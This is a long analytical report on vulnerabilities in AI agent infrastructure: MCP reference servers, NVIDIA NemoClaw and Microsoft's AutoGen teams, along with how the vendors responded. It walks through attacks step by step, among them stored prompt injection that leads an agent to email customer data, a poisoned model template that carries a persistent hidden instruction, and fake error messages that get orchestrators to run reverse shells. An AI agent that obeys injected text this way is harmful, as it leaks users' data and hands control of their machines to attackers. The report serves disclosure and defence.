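*Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, a small database engine that applications control with commands in the language SQL. The server joined text from outside directly onto an SQL command. The database received a single string that didn't mark which part the programmer had written, so an attacker could write text that the database would treat as part of the command.

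SQL injection exploits the same confusion of instructions and data as prompt injection, but databases have a reliable fix. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the data separately, and the database never treats the data as a command. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has recommended this as the first defence for more than a decade. Language models have no equivalent, which is why a flaw in the database can lead to a worse problem in the agent.

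Trend Micro illustrates this with a company that keeps its customer support tickets in SQLite:

1. An attacker submits a ticket through the public web form. The text closes the entry that the program meant to store and adds a second one, which contains instructions for a language model.
2. The second entry has the status "open". Any check for hostile text that the company runs on "pending" tickets therefore misses it.
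3. A support engineer, or an automated process, later asks the agent to work through the open tickets.
4. The agent reads the forged ticket, follows the instructions and uses its email tool to send a file of customer data to the attacker.

Trend Micro calls this stored prompt injection, because the malicious text stays in the database until an agent reads it. The closest older attack is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker stores code on a website, and the code later runs in other visitors' browsers.

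The attack could work without the database flaw. An ordinary ticket could contain the same instructions, and a company that didn't screen its tickets would be just as exposed. The SQL injection lets the attacker control where the text is stored and how the system labels it, and so avoid the screening. Fixing the SQL would close that route, but the agent would still follow instructions in a hostile ticket that arrived normally. Removing the agent's email tool would block the theft in both cases. Trend Micro recommends limiting tools as well as fixing the database flaw. Its example is a demonstration, not an attack on a real company.

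Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, and Trend Micro privately reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope", and no patch is planned. Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as a reference implementation. It also states that Anthropic had archived all its reference servers, but the project's README contradicts this. According to the archive's notice, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* page reproduces, nothing in the archive will receive security updates or bug fixes.

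An archive notice is an honest way to say that a company can't maintain every sample it has written. But the flaw was already in this code when Anthropic still maintained it, so people who copied it then saw no such notice. A patch would not have reached their copies automatically, but it would have given them a fix to merge and a public sign that something was wrong. Trend Micro gives no CVE identifier for the flaw, and the CVE catalogue has its own rules for unsupported code, so a scanner that relies on CVE records may not flag it.

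Trend Micro published a fix that owners of copies can apply by hand. They may also have to change the agent, because it sends the server a finished query. The server can keep a customer's words separate from the command only if the agent sends the two separately.

### The Postgres server: a fix that never reached the package

PostgreSQL, or Postgres, is a larger database system. The reference server for it was supposed to give agents read-only access, so a company could let an agent answer questions about customers' transactions without worrying that it would alter or delete them. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how an attacker could bypass this restriction.

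The server ran each query from the agent in a transaction, a group of commands that a database handles as a unit, and then cancelled the transaction. The transaction was read-only, so Postgres blocked any changes to data while it was open. However, the library that connected the server to Postgres accepted several commands in one string, and one of them could end the transaction early. Any commands after it ran with all the rights of the database account. An attacker could exploit this without direct access to the database, because a persuasive message to a chatbot could be enough to make the agent pass the string on.

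A deployer can reduce the damage by giving the server a read-only account. Datadog recommends this in any case, but it does not solve the whole problem. The server kept its database connections open and reused them, so a setting that one user changed could affect the next user's queries. An attacker could, for example, set an extremely short time limit to make other people's queries fail. The complete fix allows only one command per request and discards the connection afterwards.

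The fix was short, so its difficulty may have had little to do with how long it took to arrive. According to Datadog Security Labs, Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher outside Datadog reported the flaw eight days later. A Datadog engineer reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. On 9 April the engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own public fork of the server. Zed released a corrected package the same day. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server on 29 May, about six months after the first report.

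But Anthropic did not release the corrected code as a package, and version 0.6.2, the one people installed, kept the flaw. Anthropic marked the package as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it, six weeks before Datadog published its findings on 21 August. At the time of publication, the npm package registry was still recording 21,000 downloads a week, and a second version, packaged for Docker, had another 1,000. Datadog's report linked to a working demonstration of the attack.

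The package does not appear to have improved afterwards. A developer who signs as wei checked the npm registry on 30 May 2026 and found that the Postgres package had gone 541 days without a release, which puts the last one in early December 2024. The developer asked the maintainers to mark such packages as deprecated if they had abandoned them. Datadog dates the deprecation to July 2025, so the request suggests that the notice was easy to miss or incomplete. The package's published description also lacked a link to its source code, so users had no obvious place to look for a fix.

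In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project's own README listed the Postgres server as archived. Its sample configuration for new users still included the old package, so anyone who copied it would have installed the flawed package.

Zed's fork helped only those who knew about it, because it has a different package name and updating the original package does not lead anyone to it. Unlike copies of AI-Q, thousands of installations of the original could receive the publisher's fixes automatically, but Anthropic did not release the fix that way.

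### The Git server: almost six months from report to repair

Anthropic still maintains its reference server for Git, the standard system for recording changes to source code. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, a company that sells security controls for AI agents, describes three flaws in the server.

- CVE-2025-68145 is a missing check on file paths. A user could configure the server to work on one repository, but the server never compared later requests with that setting, so an agent could reach any repository on the machine.
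- CVE-2025-68143 concerns the command that creates a new repository. It worked on any folder, including one that holds private keys. Once the folder was a repository, other Git commands could read its files into the language model's context.
- CVE-2025-68144 is argument injection. The server passed text from the agent to Git without checking it, and Git could interpret that text as an option instead of the name of a version. An attacker could use this to overwrite files.

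An attacker could exploit all three flaws through indirect prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a project's README that a programmer asks an assistant to summarise. Cyata notes that the flaws put files into the model's context with "no direct exfiltration", so the attacker would still need a tool that could send the contents out.

The most serious attack, running code, needed a second tool as well as the Git server. Git can run commands specified in a repository's settings, so an attacker who could create a repository and write its settings could make Git execute code. The Git server could not write those settings, but Anthropic's reference server for files could, as could many code editors. Cyata's claim that the flaws work in any configuration "out of the box" is therefore true of reading and deleting files but not of running code. Because neither server could carry out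 that attack alone, a reviewer who examined each separately could easily have missed it.

Cyata first reported the path problem and the repository command on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that call for no action. Cyata then looked for more damaging consequences and on 6 July submitted a second report with the argument injection and the route to running code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September, and committed a fix on 17 December, 176 days after the first report and 98 days after acceptance. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) covered the findings in January.

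The first report, which Anthropic rejected, already described how an agent could escape a limit that the user had set, and that ought to have been reason enough to fix the flaw. By waiting for a more dramatic demonstration, Anthropic gave researchers an incentive to build stronger attacks before asking for help. On the other hand, organisations that receive many reports have to rank them, and the path problem looked less serious before Cyata showed what it could lead to.

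INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, appeared on 17 December, shortly before the fix was released. It described the flaw in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it and advised users to install version 2025.12.17 "when it is released". Cyata and The Hacker News both give the corrected version as 2025.12.18, which suggests that the gap lasted about a day. The flaw's severity score also depends on the version of the scoring system. The Hacker News gives 8.1 under version 3 and 6.4 under version 4, while INCIBE gives 6.3 under version 4 and classes the flaw as medium. An organisation that treats only scores above 7 as urgent could therefore prioritise the flaw under version 3 but not under version 4.

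Anthropic put the same "not production-ready" label on the Git and SQLite servers, yet it repaired the Git server and declined to repair the SQLite one. Whether it still maintained the code seems to have mattered more than the label. The written rules for reporting flaws were less clear. One version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the reference servers makes the repository ineligible for vulnerability reports. Another version only rules out payment for reports and thanks researchers who report flaws in good faith. A researcher who read the stricter version might never have contacted Anthropic about the Git server.

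Package users could get the December fix by updating, but owners of forks had to merge it. The archive also contains a Git server, according to the Glama copy of its notice. Anyone who took the code from there would have a copy that the project has said it will not fix, even though a maintained server of the same name exists elsewhere.

### A disputed default in the kits

In April 2026 the security company OX Security objected to the design of the kits' method for starting local servers. The method, called stdio, lets a client start a server on the same machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every running program has. The client's configuration gives a command and its arguments, and the kit runs them. If the resulting program responds as an MCP server, the kit returns a connection to it. Otherwise the kit returns an error, but by then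 the command has already run.

This is harmless when a laptop's owner writes the configuration, since they can already run any program on it. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else choose the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* shows how easily this happens. A developer builds a web page where users can add their own MCP servers, and passes what they type to the kit, which gives no warning of the risk. Anyone who can open the page can then run commands on the developer's server.

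The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant with a setting for custom servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. They then found it in many other products and made more than 30 disclosures. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that so many similar failures point to a fault in the shared design. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lends this some support by listing five earlier CVE records in which other researchers had reported the same pattern in separate products.

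Anthropic declined to change the behaviour. According to OX Security, Anthropic called it expected, described the execution model as a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking what users enter. Other maintainers responded similarly. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes LangChain as saying that application authors must check untrusted input, and FastMCP's developers as denying that this is a vulnerability. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the main defence is flexibility, on the grounds that a universal standard should not restrict what developers can build with it.

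There is a good case for Anthropic's position. The only way to check whether a program is a working MCP server is to start it, so a kit cannot make that check before the command runs. The important question is who may choose the command, and only the application can identify its users. ARMO, another security vendor, points out that other widely used developer tools work in the same way. Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, has started programs from configuration files since about 2015, and ARMO argues that if OX Security is right, Jupyter has had a critical flaw for a decade. Some code editors also run a command from a project's settings as soon as someone opens the folder.

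That comparison does not settle the matter, because a practice can be both common and dangerous. ARMO itself considers the code editors' behaviour worse than MCP's. The comparison also works best for software that one person runs on their own machine, but many of the affected products were web applications that strangers could reach. ARMO says MCP at least requires approval for each server, but OX Security found that in Windsurf, an AI code editor, a hostile web page could make the assistant add a new server to its own configuration and start it without approval.

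OX Security suggested two changes to Anthropic. In the first, developers would define a list of permitted commands, and users could choose only from that list. In the second, the kit would reject arbitrary commands unless a developer switched on a setting with an alarming name. OX Security claims that one such change would immediately protect every product built on the kits.

This claim is too optimistic. Products keep using old versions of a library until someone updates them, and forks may never be updated. A developer whose application exists to let users add servers would probably switch the dangerous setting on. The list has to cover arguments as well as command names, as OX Security's own tests showed. The agent builder Flowise permitted only certain commands, but one of them could run other commands when given certain arguments. A list of complete, fixed commands would be much safer,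 although users couldn't add anything new.

The alarming setting is still a good idea. It would not stop a determined developer, but it would make the risk visible to anyone who reviewed the code, and careful developers would only have to add one line. Smimite, whose team publishes its own MCP server, distinguishes the advisory's headline, which describes a critical flaw at the core of the protocol, from its narrower technical finding that some applications let untrusted people choose the command. On this reading, Anthropic can be right that the protocol is not broken and still have given developers an interface that is easy to misuse.

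The project's documentation addresses parts of the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* require clients with one-click installation to show the user the exact, full command and wait for approval. They recommend stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the specification and kits warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", and excludes certain attacks in which a client and the server it started harm each other. Neither rule quite fits a web application where a stranger fills in the command, because an attacker can approve their own command and is a third party rather than the client or the server.

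After OX Security's first report, Anthropic added a recommendation that developers use stdio adapters "with caution", according to flyingpenguin. The default remains for now, but the project has assigned stdio process isolation to one of its working groups, so the design may change.

### Repairs in products built on the kits

Without a change in the kits, each product needed its own repair. The table covers some of the products that OX Security reported.

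| Product | How an attacker could choose the command | Response as OX Security records it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user adds a server | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Anyone can register an account and add a server | Listed as patched in the announcement, but the advisory still lists all versions as affected |
| DocsGPT | An altered network request selects a hidden stdio option | Fixed on the hosted service; version 0.15.0 for self-hosting listed as affected |
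| Letta | An altered network request selects a hidden stdio option | Fixed on the hosted service; all versions of the public code listed as affected |
| Upsonic | Arguments to a permitted command run something else | Warning added from version 0.72.0 |
| Windsurf | A hostile web page makes the assistant edit its configuration | Reported, no fix listed |
| GPT Researcher | A hostile web page, or an interface without a login | Reported, no fix listed |

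Of the ten products in the announcement, three had patches, one had a warning, and six had only a report. Some of the six may have released fixes since. The announcement lists Bisheng and another product, Jaaz, under the same CVE number, but the advisory lists them under different ones, so a deployer who searched for the wrong number would find the wrong product.

The developers behind DocsGPT and Letta run hosted services and also publish the code for others to run, so "patched" can refer to either one. They could repair the hosted service at once because they controlled it, but organisations running their own copies had to wait for a new public version and then install it. The repair may even have left these organisations worse off for a while, since anyone comparing the two systems could see what had changed.

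OX Security demonstrated the Letta flaw on Letta's production servers. The researchers found the hidden option by reading Letta's public code, then altered a request to the live service and ran a command there. They did something similar on five other platforms. Testing a private copy would have shown that the code was vulnerable without running commands on a system with paying customers, but it would not have shown that the hosted service had no further protection. The live test provided that useful evidence, but it created a risk for people who had no part in the research.

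Several maintainers made no change because they rejected the report. OX Security says these include the maintainers of NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit and of a project from AWS Labs. Some argued that their software is meant to let users run code. Others said that they supply only the connecting layer, or that the commands run in a sandbox. OX Security accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide where other attacks come from. AI-Q uses the NeMo Agent Toolkit, so it may inherit the default. That would matter only if a deployment built on AI-Q let untrusted people, or an agent they influence, set the launch command.

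### What forks, downloads and instances measure

The three companies that gave figures for exposure used different measures, and none of them counted people at risk.

Trend Micro wrote that developers had forked or copied the SQLite server more than 5,000 times, and concluded that the flaw exists in thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. A fork on the code-hosting site GitHub is a personal copy of a whole repository, and the SQLite server shared its repository with the other reference servers. The figure therefore almost certainly counts copies of the entire collection, including any made by people who wanted only a different server, such as the one for Google Maps.

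Many people fork a repository to propose a change or keep a copy, and never run the code. A company can also download the code without forking it and build a product that thousands of customers use. The number of forks may therefore be far above or below the number of live systems.

Downloads are closer to actual use, because people normally download a package to run it, but the count records transfers rather than users. *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, a post on the small security blog Patch Day Alert, notes that automated builds and mirrors (copies of a registry that update themselves) inflate such figures. If a company's test system installed the Postgres package afresh 30 times a day, it would add 210 downloads a week, and a hundred such companies would account for all 21,000 that Datadog found. The count can also understate use, since a company may download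 a package once and distribute it internally to hundreds of employees.

Even so, Datadog's figure is informative, because weekly downloads of a deprecated package show that flawed code was still being installed, which a total number of forks cannot show. OX Security's figure of 150 million is much less useful. It adds up all past downloads of many packages, and most of those downloads had nothing to do with an application that lets strangers choose a command. The figure is also presented carelessly, since OX Security's page *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives 150 million in the title and 50 million in the text.

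The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable instances has a similar weakness. OX Security found 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with stdio active and extrapolated the rest, according to the press article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX Security usually reports "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances, but on one page it reports more than 200,000 "exposed servers". If most of these systems are not on the public internet, a stranger cannot reach them directly, although a hostile document or web page might still affect some of them. Active stdio also does not prove that an outsider can choose the command on any of the 7,000 servers.

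OX Security also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find more than 915 public instances of Langflow, an agent builder whose flaw it could exploit without logging in. This narrower count is more convincing because it covers a specific product with a known flaw, on machines an attacker could reach, though some may have been test machines or had other protection.

To estimate how many derived deployments are exposed, one would need something like

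exposed deployments = copies × share in live use × share still unpatched × share that an attacker can reach.

Only the first quantity has a published estimate, and the others could change the answer greatly. If 5% of 5,000 copies are in live use, half of those are unpatched, and an attacker can reach 20% of the unpatched ones, then 25 systems are exposed. With shares of 30%, 90% and 60%, the number is 810. These percentages are invented, but the published figures don't rule out either set. The number of affected people is even harder to estimate, because one system might hold a hobbyist's notes and another a bank's records.

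## NVIDIA NemoClaw: security fixes for software labelled not ready for production

NVIDIA tells people not to run its NemoClaw software in production, and the Model Context Protocol project gives a similar warning about Anthropic's reference servers. Anthropic declined to patch its archived SQLite server, but NVIDIA has issued CVE identifiers and fixes for NemoClaw's flaws, including one that attackers exploit through prompt injection. NVIDIA's security notices help people who run the software anyway, although the August notice did not make clear which versions were safe.

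### What NemoClaw adds to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its user's machine, where it can execute code and use the internet. One programmer created it in November 2025. By March 2026 it had more than 250,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, more than Linux, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security*. Its freedom to act led to accidents, such as an agent trying to delete an entire email inbox. On 16 March 2026, NVIDIA released an early preview of NemoClaw, which is meant to make OpenClaw safer to run.

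One command installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox. OpenShell limits which files and processes the agent can use, and its network rules may require a person to approve a connection. The agent's requests to a language model pass through a gateway, which can supply the access keys so the agent never receives them. The model can run on NVIDIA's servers or on the user's own machine.

NVIDIA (2026) calls the software "not production-ready" in the project's README and gives its purpose as "to gather feedback and enable early experimentation". In the documentation, NVIDIA tells users, "Do not use this software in production environments."

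NVIDIA's promotion of NemoClaw gives a different impression from its documentation. At the launch, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had worked with OpenClaw's creator to make the assistant "enterprise secure". NVIDIA's blog post *Nemotron Labs* presents NemoClaw as a blueprint for organisations, with hardened default settings. A manager who had heard only the promotion could easily approve a deployment that the documentation forbids.

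NVIDIA published two of the following flaws on 28 April 2026 and the third on 25 August.

| CVE identifier | Component | CVSS score | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24222 | Creation of the sandbox | 8.6 | Before 0.0.18 | 0.0.18 |
| CVE-2026-24231 | Check on endpoint addresses | 6.3 | Before 0.0.13 | 0.0.13 |
| CVE-2026-65105 | Setup of the local model server | 8.1 | 0 to 0.0.25 | A change in 0.0.25, according to NVIDIA; 0.0.35, according to the finders |

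### Secrets within the agent's reach

Environment variables are named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts, and they often hold passwords and access keys. When NemoClaw created a sandbox, it did not properly restrict the host machine's variables, so the agent inside could read some of them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), which NVIDIA supplied to the CVE catalogue, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent read these variables and send them out.

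Suppose a developer keeps the key to a cloud account in such a variable and asks the agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page instructs the agent to send its variables to the attacker's website. If the network rules allow the connection, the attacker gets the key and can use the cloud account without going through the agent again.

The CVE identifier covers harm that arrives by prompt injection, but the fault NVIDIA catalogued and repaired is an ordinary software bug that exposed the variables to the sandbox. A version number can separate copies with this bug from copies without it, but it cannot do the same for a language model's tendency to follow hostile text. A malicious page can presumably still mislead an agent in version 0.0.18, but the attacker has less to steal.

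The severity score fits prompt injection less well. NVIDIA rated the attack's complexity as low, which in CVSS means an attacker can expect repeated success. In the AI-Q tests, however, the same injected text could work in one run and fail in the next. CVSS has no entry for a success rate, so the score of 8.6 reflects what happens when an injection works, not how often one does. The low rating is still defensible because an attacker can keep trying. A day after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment that attackers could automate the attack, though it knew of no exploitation.

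### A gap in the address check

CVE-2026-24231 is a flaw in a function that checks the web addresses of services NemoClaw will contact. The check is meant to prevent server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly, such as a private service on the same machine. According to *CVE-2026-24231 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the function failed to block addresses in the range that begins with 0.

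On many systems, requests to 0.0.0.0 and the more familiar 127.0.0.1 both go to the machine that sent them. A check that blocks only 127.0.0.1 therefore misses requests to 0.0.0.0.

The attacker has to supply the address through a configuration file or a command-line option, so a user has to take part. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24231* (2026) gives the resulting score as 6.3, the lowest of the three. But this condition is not hard to meet for software that people are meant to copy and adapt, because developers routinely take configuration files from tutorials and each other's repositories, and an attacker could publish one that looks helpful.

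### A model server open to the network

Users can run the model on their own hardware with the popular program Ollama. By default, Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach. The agent's sandbox runs in a Docker container that could not reach that address either, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has.

In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) explain that this let any device on the same network use the model, read its settings, change it or delete it, because Ollama has no sign-in. Both are researchers at Oasis Security, which sells security for AI agents and other automated accounts. The installer correctly told users that Ollama was on "localhost", the machine's name for itself, but did not mention that other devices on the network could reach it too.

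A remote attacker could also get in if the user visited a malicious web page. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from accessing another, and they tell websites apart by name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker first points a website name they own at their server, which delivers the page. They then point the same name at the user's machine. The browser treats both as the same website, so it lets the page send requests to Ollama.

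Ollama already had a defence against DNS rebinding. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) traces it to 2024, when Ollama's developers responded to an earlier report of the attack by rejecting requests addressed to unfamiliar names. But Ollama skips that check when it listens on anything other than the machine's private address, so NemoClaw's setting turned it off. Anyone reviewing Ollama with its normal settings would have found the defence working, and the NemoClaw line that disabled it looks like routine network configuration.

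Someone else noticed the flaw before Oasis Security did. On 31 March 2026, 147 days before NVIDIA published the CVE identifier, *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (fdzdev, 2026) publicly proposed changing the setting in all three places where NemoClaw used it. The proposal named both the exposure to the local network and DNS rebinding. It also cited an NVIDIA bug number, which suggests that the company already had an internal record of the problem. NVIDIA asks people to report vulnerabilities privately, but this proposal was in the public repository, where anyone could read it, and it was still open in mid-April.

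Changing the setting alone might have cut some agents off from their model. fdzdev argued that containers could still reach Ollama at 127.0.0.1, but NVIDIA's own testers had reported in *Linux onboarding for Ollama does not explain required container-reachable bind address* that containers could not do so on a Linux machine. NVIDIA's later design for Linux and macOS keeps Ollama on the private address and puts a proxy in front of it that accepts only requests with a secret token. This took more work than changing one address, which may account for some of the delay. NVIDIA could have quickly added a warning to the installer in the meantime.

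### Why a new conversation did not help

An attacker with access to the model server could do something more lasting than use the user's processor. Ollama uses a template to join the agent's separate messages into the single stream of text the model receives, marking where each message begins and ends. It stores this template with the model, outside the agent's sandbox.

Itach and Luz considered planting an instruction in the model's built-in system prompt, which holds standing instructions, but OpenClaw replaces that prompt with its own in each conversation. They instead altered the template to add an instruction of their choice to whatever system prompt arrived. The rest of the template stayed the same, and the model otherwise behaved as before.

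When the user then opens a new conversation, OpenClaw sends its clean instructions, Ollama applies the altered template, and the model receives the attacker's sentence with them. Clearing the chat history does not remove the sentence because it was never in the history. The sandbox can work as designed and still not prevent this, because it limits what the agent can do to the machine but does not inspect the text that Ollama assembles outside the sandbox.

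The researchers demonstrated this by sending the agent the same simple prompt before and after a browser visited their page. The second answer contained a harmless marker they had planted. They list worse instructions an attacker could plant, such as to write insecure code, hide security warnings or send files to an outside address. The demonstration shows that the change persists, but a model might follow a request for a marker more readily than a request to steal files. The damage would also depend on the agent's permissions, since an agent that can write to a company's source code could do serious harm without escaping its sandbox.

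Luz overstates the problem when he or she says in Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw Lets a Single Web Page Hijack* (2026) that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". An operator can read the template from Ollama, as the attack does in its first step, and compare it with a clean copy. Few users would think to look, however, since the model's name and size do not change.

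Updating NemoClaw would probably not remove an altered template, because the template belongs to Ollama's copy of the model. Uninstalling NemoClaw also leaves the downloaded models in place unless the user adds an option to delete them. Users who suspect tampering can restore the template or download the model again.

### Which version contains the fix

On the morning of 25 August, deployers could read how the attack worked, but NVIDIA had not officially said which version was safe. Expert Insights reported that day that Oasis Security's research named no patched version and that NVIDIA had not yet published a bulletin. NVIDIA published one later that day. Itach and Luz say they told NVIDIA before publishing but give no date, so it is unclear how long the company had to respond.

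The bulletin was hard to act on. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists versions 0 to 0.0.25 as affected but also names a commit associated with version 0.0.25 as the security update. A commit is a recorded change to the source code with its own identifier, in this case f06796ff3. Two people could both be running 0.0.25 while only one has the fix, so eSecurity Planet advises administrators to check for the commit rather than trust the version number.

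Someone who runs NemoClaw from a full copy of the repository can easily check for the fix, because Git can show whether the history includes the commit. The check is harder for people who used NVIDIA's installer, which delivers NemoClaw as a package that people normally identify by version number. It is also harder for a deployer who copied the fix into a modified version by hand, because that commit will have a different identifier and a search for NVIDIA's would wrongly suggest that the fix is missing. In both cases, checking which address Ollama listens on is more reliable.

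Luz told The Hacker News that the flaw was fixed on macOS and Linux in version 0.0.35, which is later than the version NVIDIA gives. Both accounts could be correct if the commit in 0.0.25 fixed part of the problem and later releases fixed the rest, but neither is reported to have explained the difference. The cautious choice is to install 0.0.35 or later and also check the address.

On Windows, updating may not be enough. According to Luz, NVIDIA has not fixed the flaw for Windows or for the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine. Version 0.0.34 instead added a Windows installation with a warning. The Hacker News checked this against NVIDIA's documentation and found that one WSL setup does keep Ollama on its private address, but the option that runs Ollama directly on Windows still opens it to every network connection without a sign-in. NVIDIA's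 CVE entry mentions only Linux, so a Windows user who relied on it could conclude that they had nothing to do. In its instructions for NemoClaw, Ollama also advises some users to set the address to 0.0.0.0, which could expose a machine again after NVIDIA's update had fixed it.

*NVIDIA NemoClaw* (stack.watch, 2026) records that NVIDIA's severity rating listed the flaw's effect on integrity as "none". Integrity covers unauthorised changes, and altering the template is one. Rating that effect as "high" would raise the CVSS score from 8.1 to 8.8. NVIDIA also scored the flaw as an attack from the same local network, not from a web page. A deployer on a trusted home or office network might therefore put off the update, even though a malicious web page could still reach them there.

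Attackers do not seem to have used the flaw before its publication. The Hacker News knew of no exploitation as of 25 August, and OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Access to NVIDIA NemoClaw Inference Service* (2026) puts the likelihood of exploitation below 1%. Such estimates are weak evidence about changes to a template on somebody's laptop, because the owner might never discover the change.

### What advisories do for preview software

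NVIDIA published at least eight other CVE identifiers for NemoClaw on the same day. Several concern the software around the sandbox. NemoClaw's main convenience is that it installs with a single command, but stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) reports that the installation process could run untrusted code. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw OS Cmd Injection via Telegram Bridge (CVE-2026-65096)* (2026) describes a way to run commands through the link to the messaging service Telegram. *CVE-2026-65098* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, lists weak authentication in the remote-access helper, with a score of 8.1.

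NemoClaw's long list of vulnerability identifiers may only mean that more people have examined it and that NVIDIA publishes what they find, so it does not prove that NemoClaw is worse than similar software with none. NVIDIA could have pointed to its warning that the software is not ready for production and called all these reports out of scope. It could also have fixed the code without announcing it, as is common with early software, but users would then have had no particular reason to update.

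The warning against production use does little to reduce the danger of these particular flaws. A developer who obeys it and only experiments with NemoClaw on a laptop still has real access keys in environment variables and still visits web pages in the laptop's browser. That developer is the likely victim and needs a formal notice as much as any company does. There are still reasons for the quieter approach. Alpha software changes constantly, each advisory takes staff time, and a formal notice may lead users to expect a level of support that NVIDIA has not promised.

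People get the notices partly through other databases, where details can be lost. NVIDIA wrote the affected versions of CVE-2026-24222 as a phrase, "All versions prior to v0.0.18", in a field meant for a machine-readable version number. OSV's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), an entry in an open database that vulnerability scanners can search, lists the range as unresolved, so a scanner that depends on it may miss an affected copy. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35756 · Nvidia · Nemoclaw* (2026) stated that no information about a fixed version was available, although NVIDIA's own entry had named 0.0.18.

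## Microsoft's AutoGen and Magentic-One: attacks tested on private copies

Microsoft's AutoGen comes with ready-made teams of agents that can write and run programs, whereas the first AI-Q could only search and read. AutoGen is a framework, but these teams work as soon as a developer starts them, so they are close to blueprints. One of them is Magentic-One, a general-purpose assistant that Microsoft published in November 2024.

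In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three AutoGen teams in a laboratory at Cornell Tech, as well as two other open-source frameworks, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They changed the default settings as little as possible, and found that a single hostile file or web page could often make a team run the attacker's program.

### An error message that gets a program run

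In Magentic-One, a language model called the orchestrator reads the other agents' reports and decides which of them acts next. One agent reads files, one browses the web, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator also keeps a written record of the plan and progress.

Suppose a user asks the team to show the contents of a file received by email. The file-reading agent opens it and finds what looks like an error message, to the effect that the file is locked and can be read only by running it as a Python program. The rest of the file is a program. The agent passes all this to the orchestrator as its result. The orchestrator's job is to work around errors, so it has the code-running agent run the file. In most of the tests, the program was a reverse shell, which gives someone elsewhere a command line on the victim's machine.

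In the main web version, the page first gets the team to download and open a file of this kind, and the attack then continues as before.

Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking and present it as different from prompt injection. The hostile text looks like the status messages that agents use to coordinate, and it reaches the orchestrator through an agent that the orchestrator trusts. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. As evidence of the difference, the researchers report that three older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same systems.

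Under the broader definition used here, the attack is still indirect prompt injection. In the comparison, text written for the way these teams work did far better than generic text. Lakera's researchers adapted their attacks to AI-Q for the same reason.

Safety training in the individual models gave little protection. When the user openly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. When the request arrived as an error message on the web, AutoGen teams built on the same model ran one in 58% to 73% of tests. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it.

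### Success rates by design and model

The researchers tested three AutoGen designs. Selector resembles Magentic-One but keeps no written record of the plan. Round Robin has no orchestrator, and its agents take turns in a fixed order. Each percentage in the table comes from 60 runs: two wordings of the user's request, each paired with three versions of the error message, with ten repetitions of each pairing. The last column is the plain average of the four models' percentages.

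| Design | Source of the attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Web page | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| Magentic-One | Local file | 97% | 35% | 97% | 3% | 58% |
| Selector | Web page | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| Selector | Local file | 95% | 70% | 70% | 20% | 64% |
| Round Robin | Web page | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
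| Round Robin | Local file | 87% | 68% | 77% | 0% | 58% |

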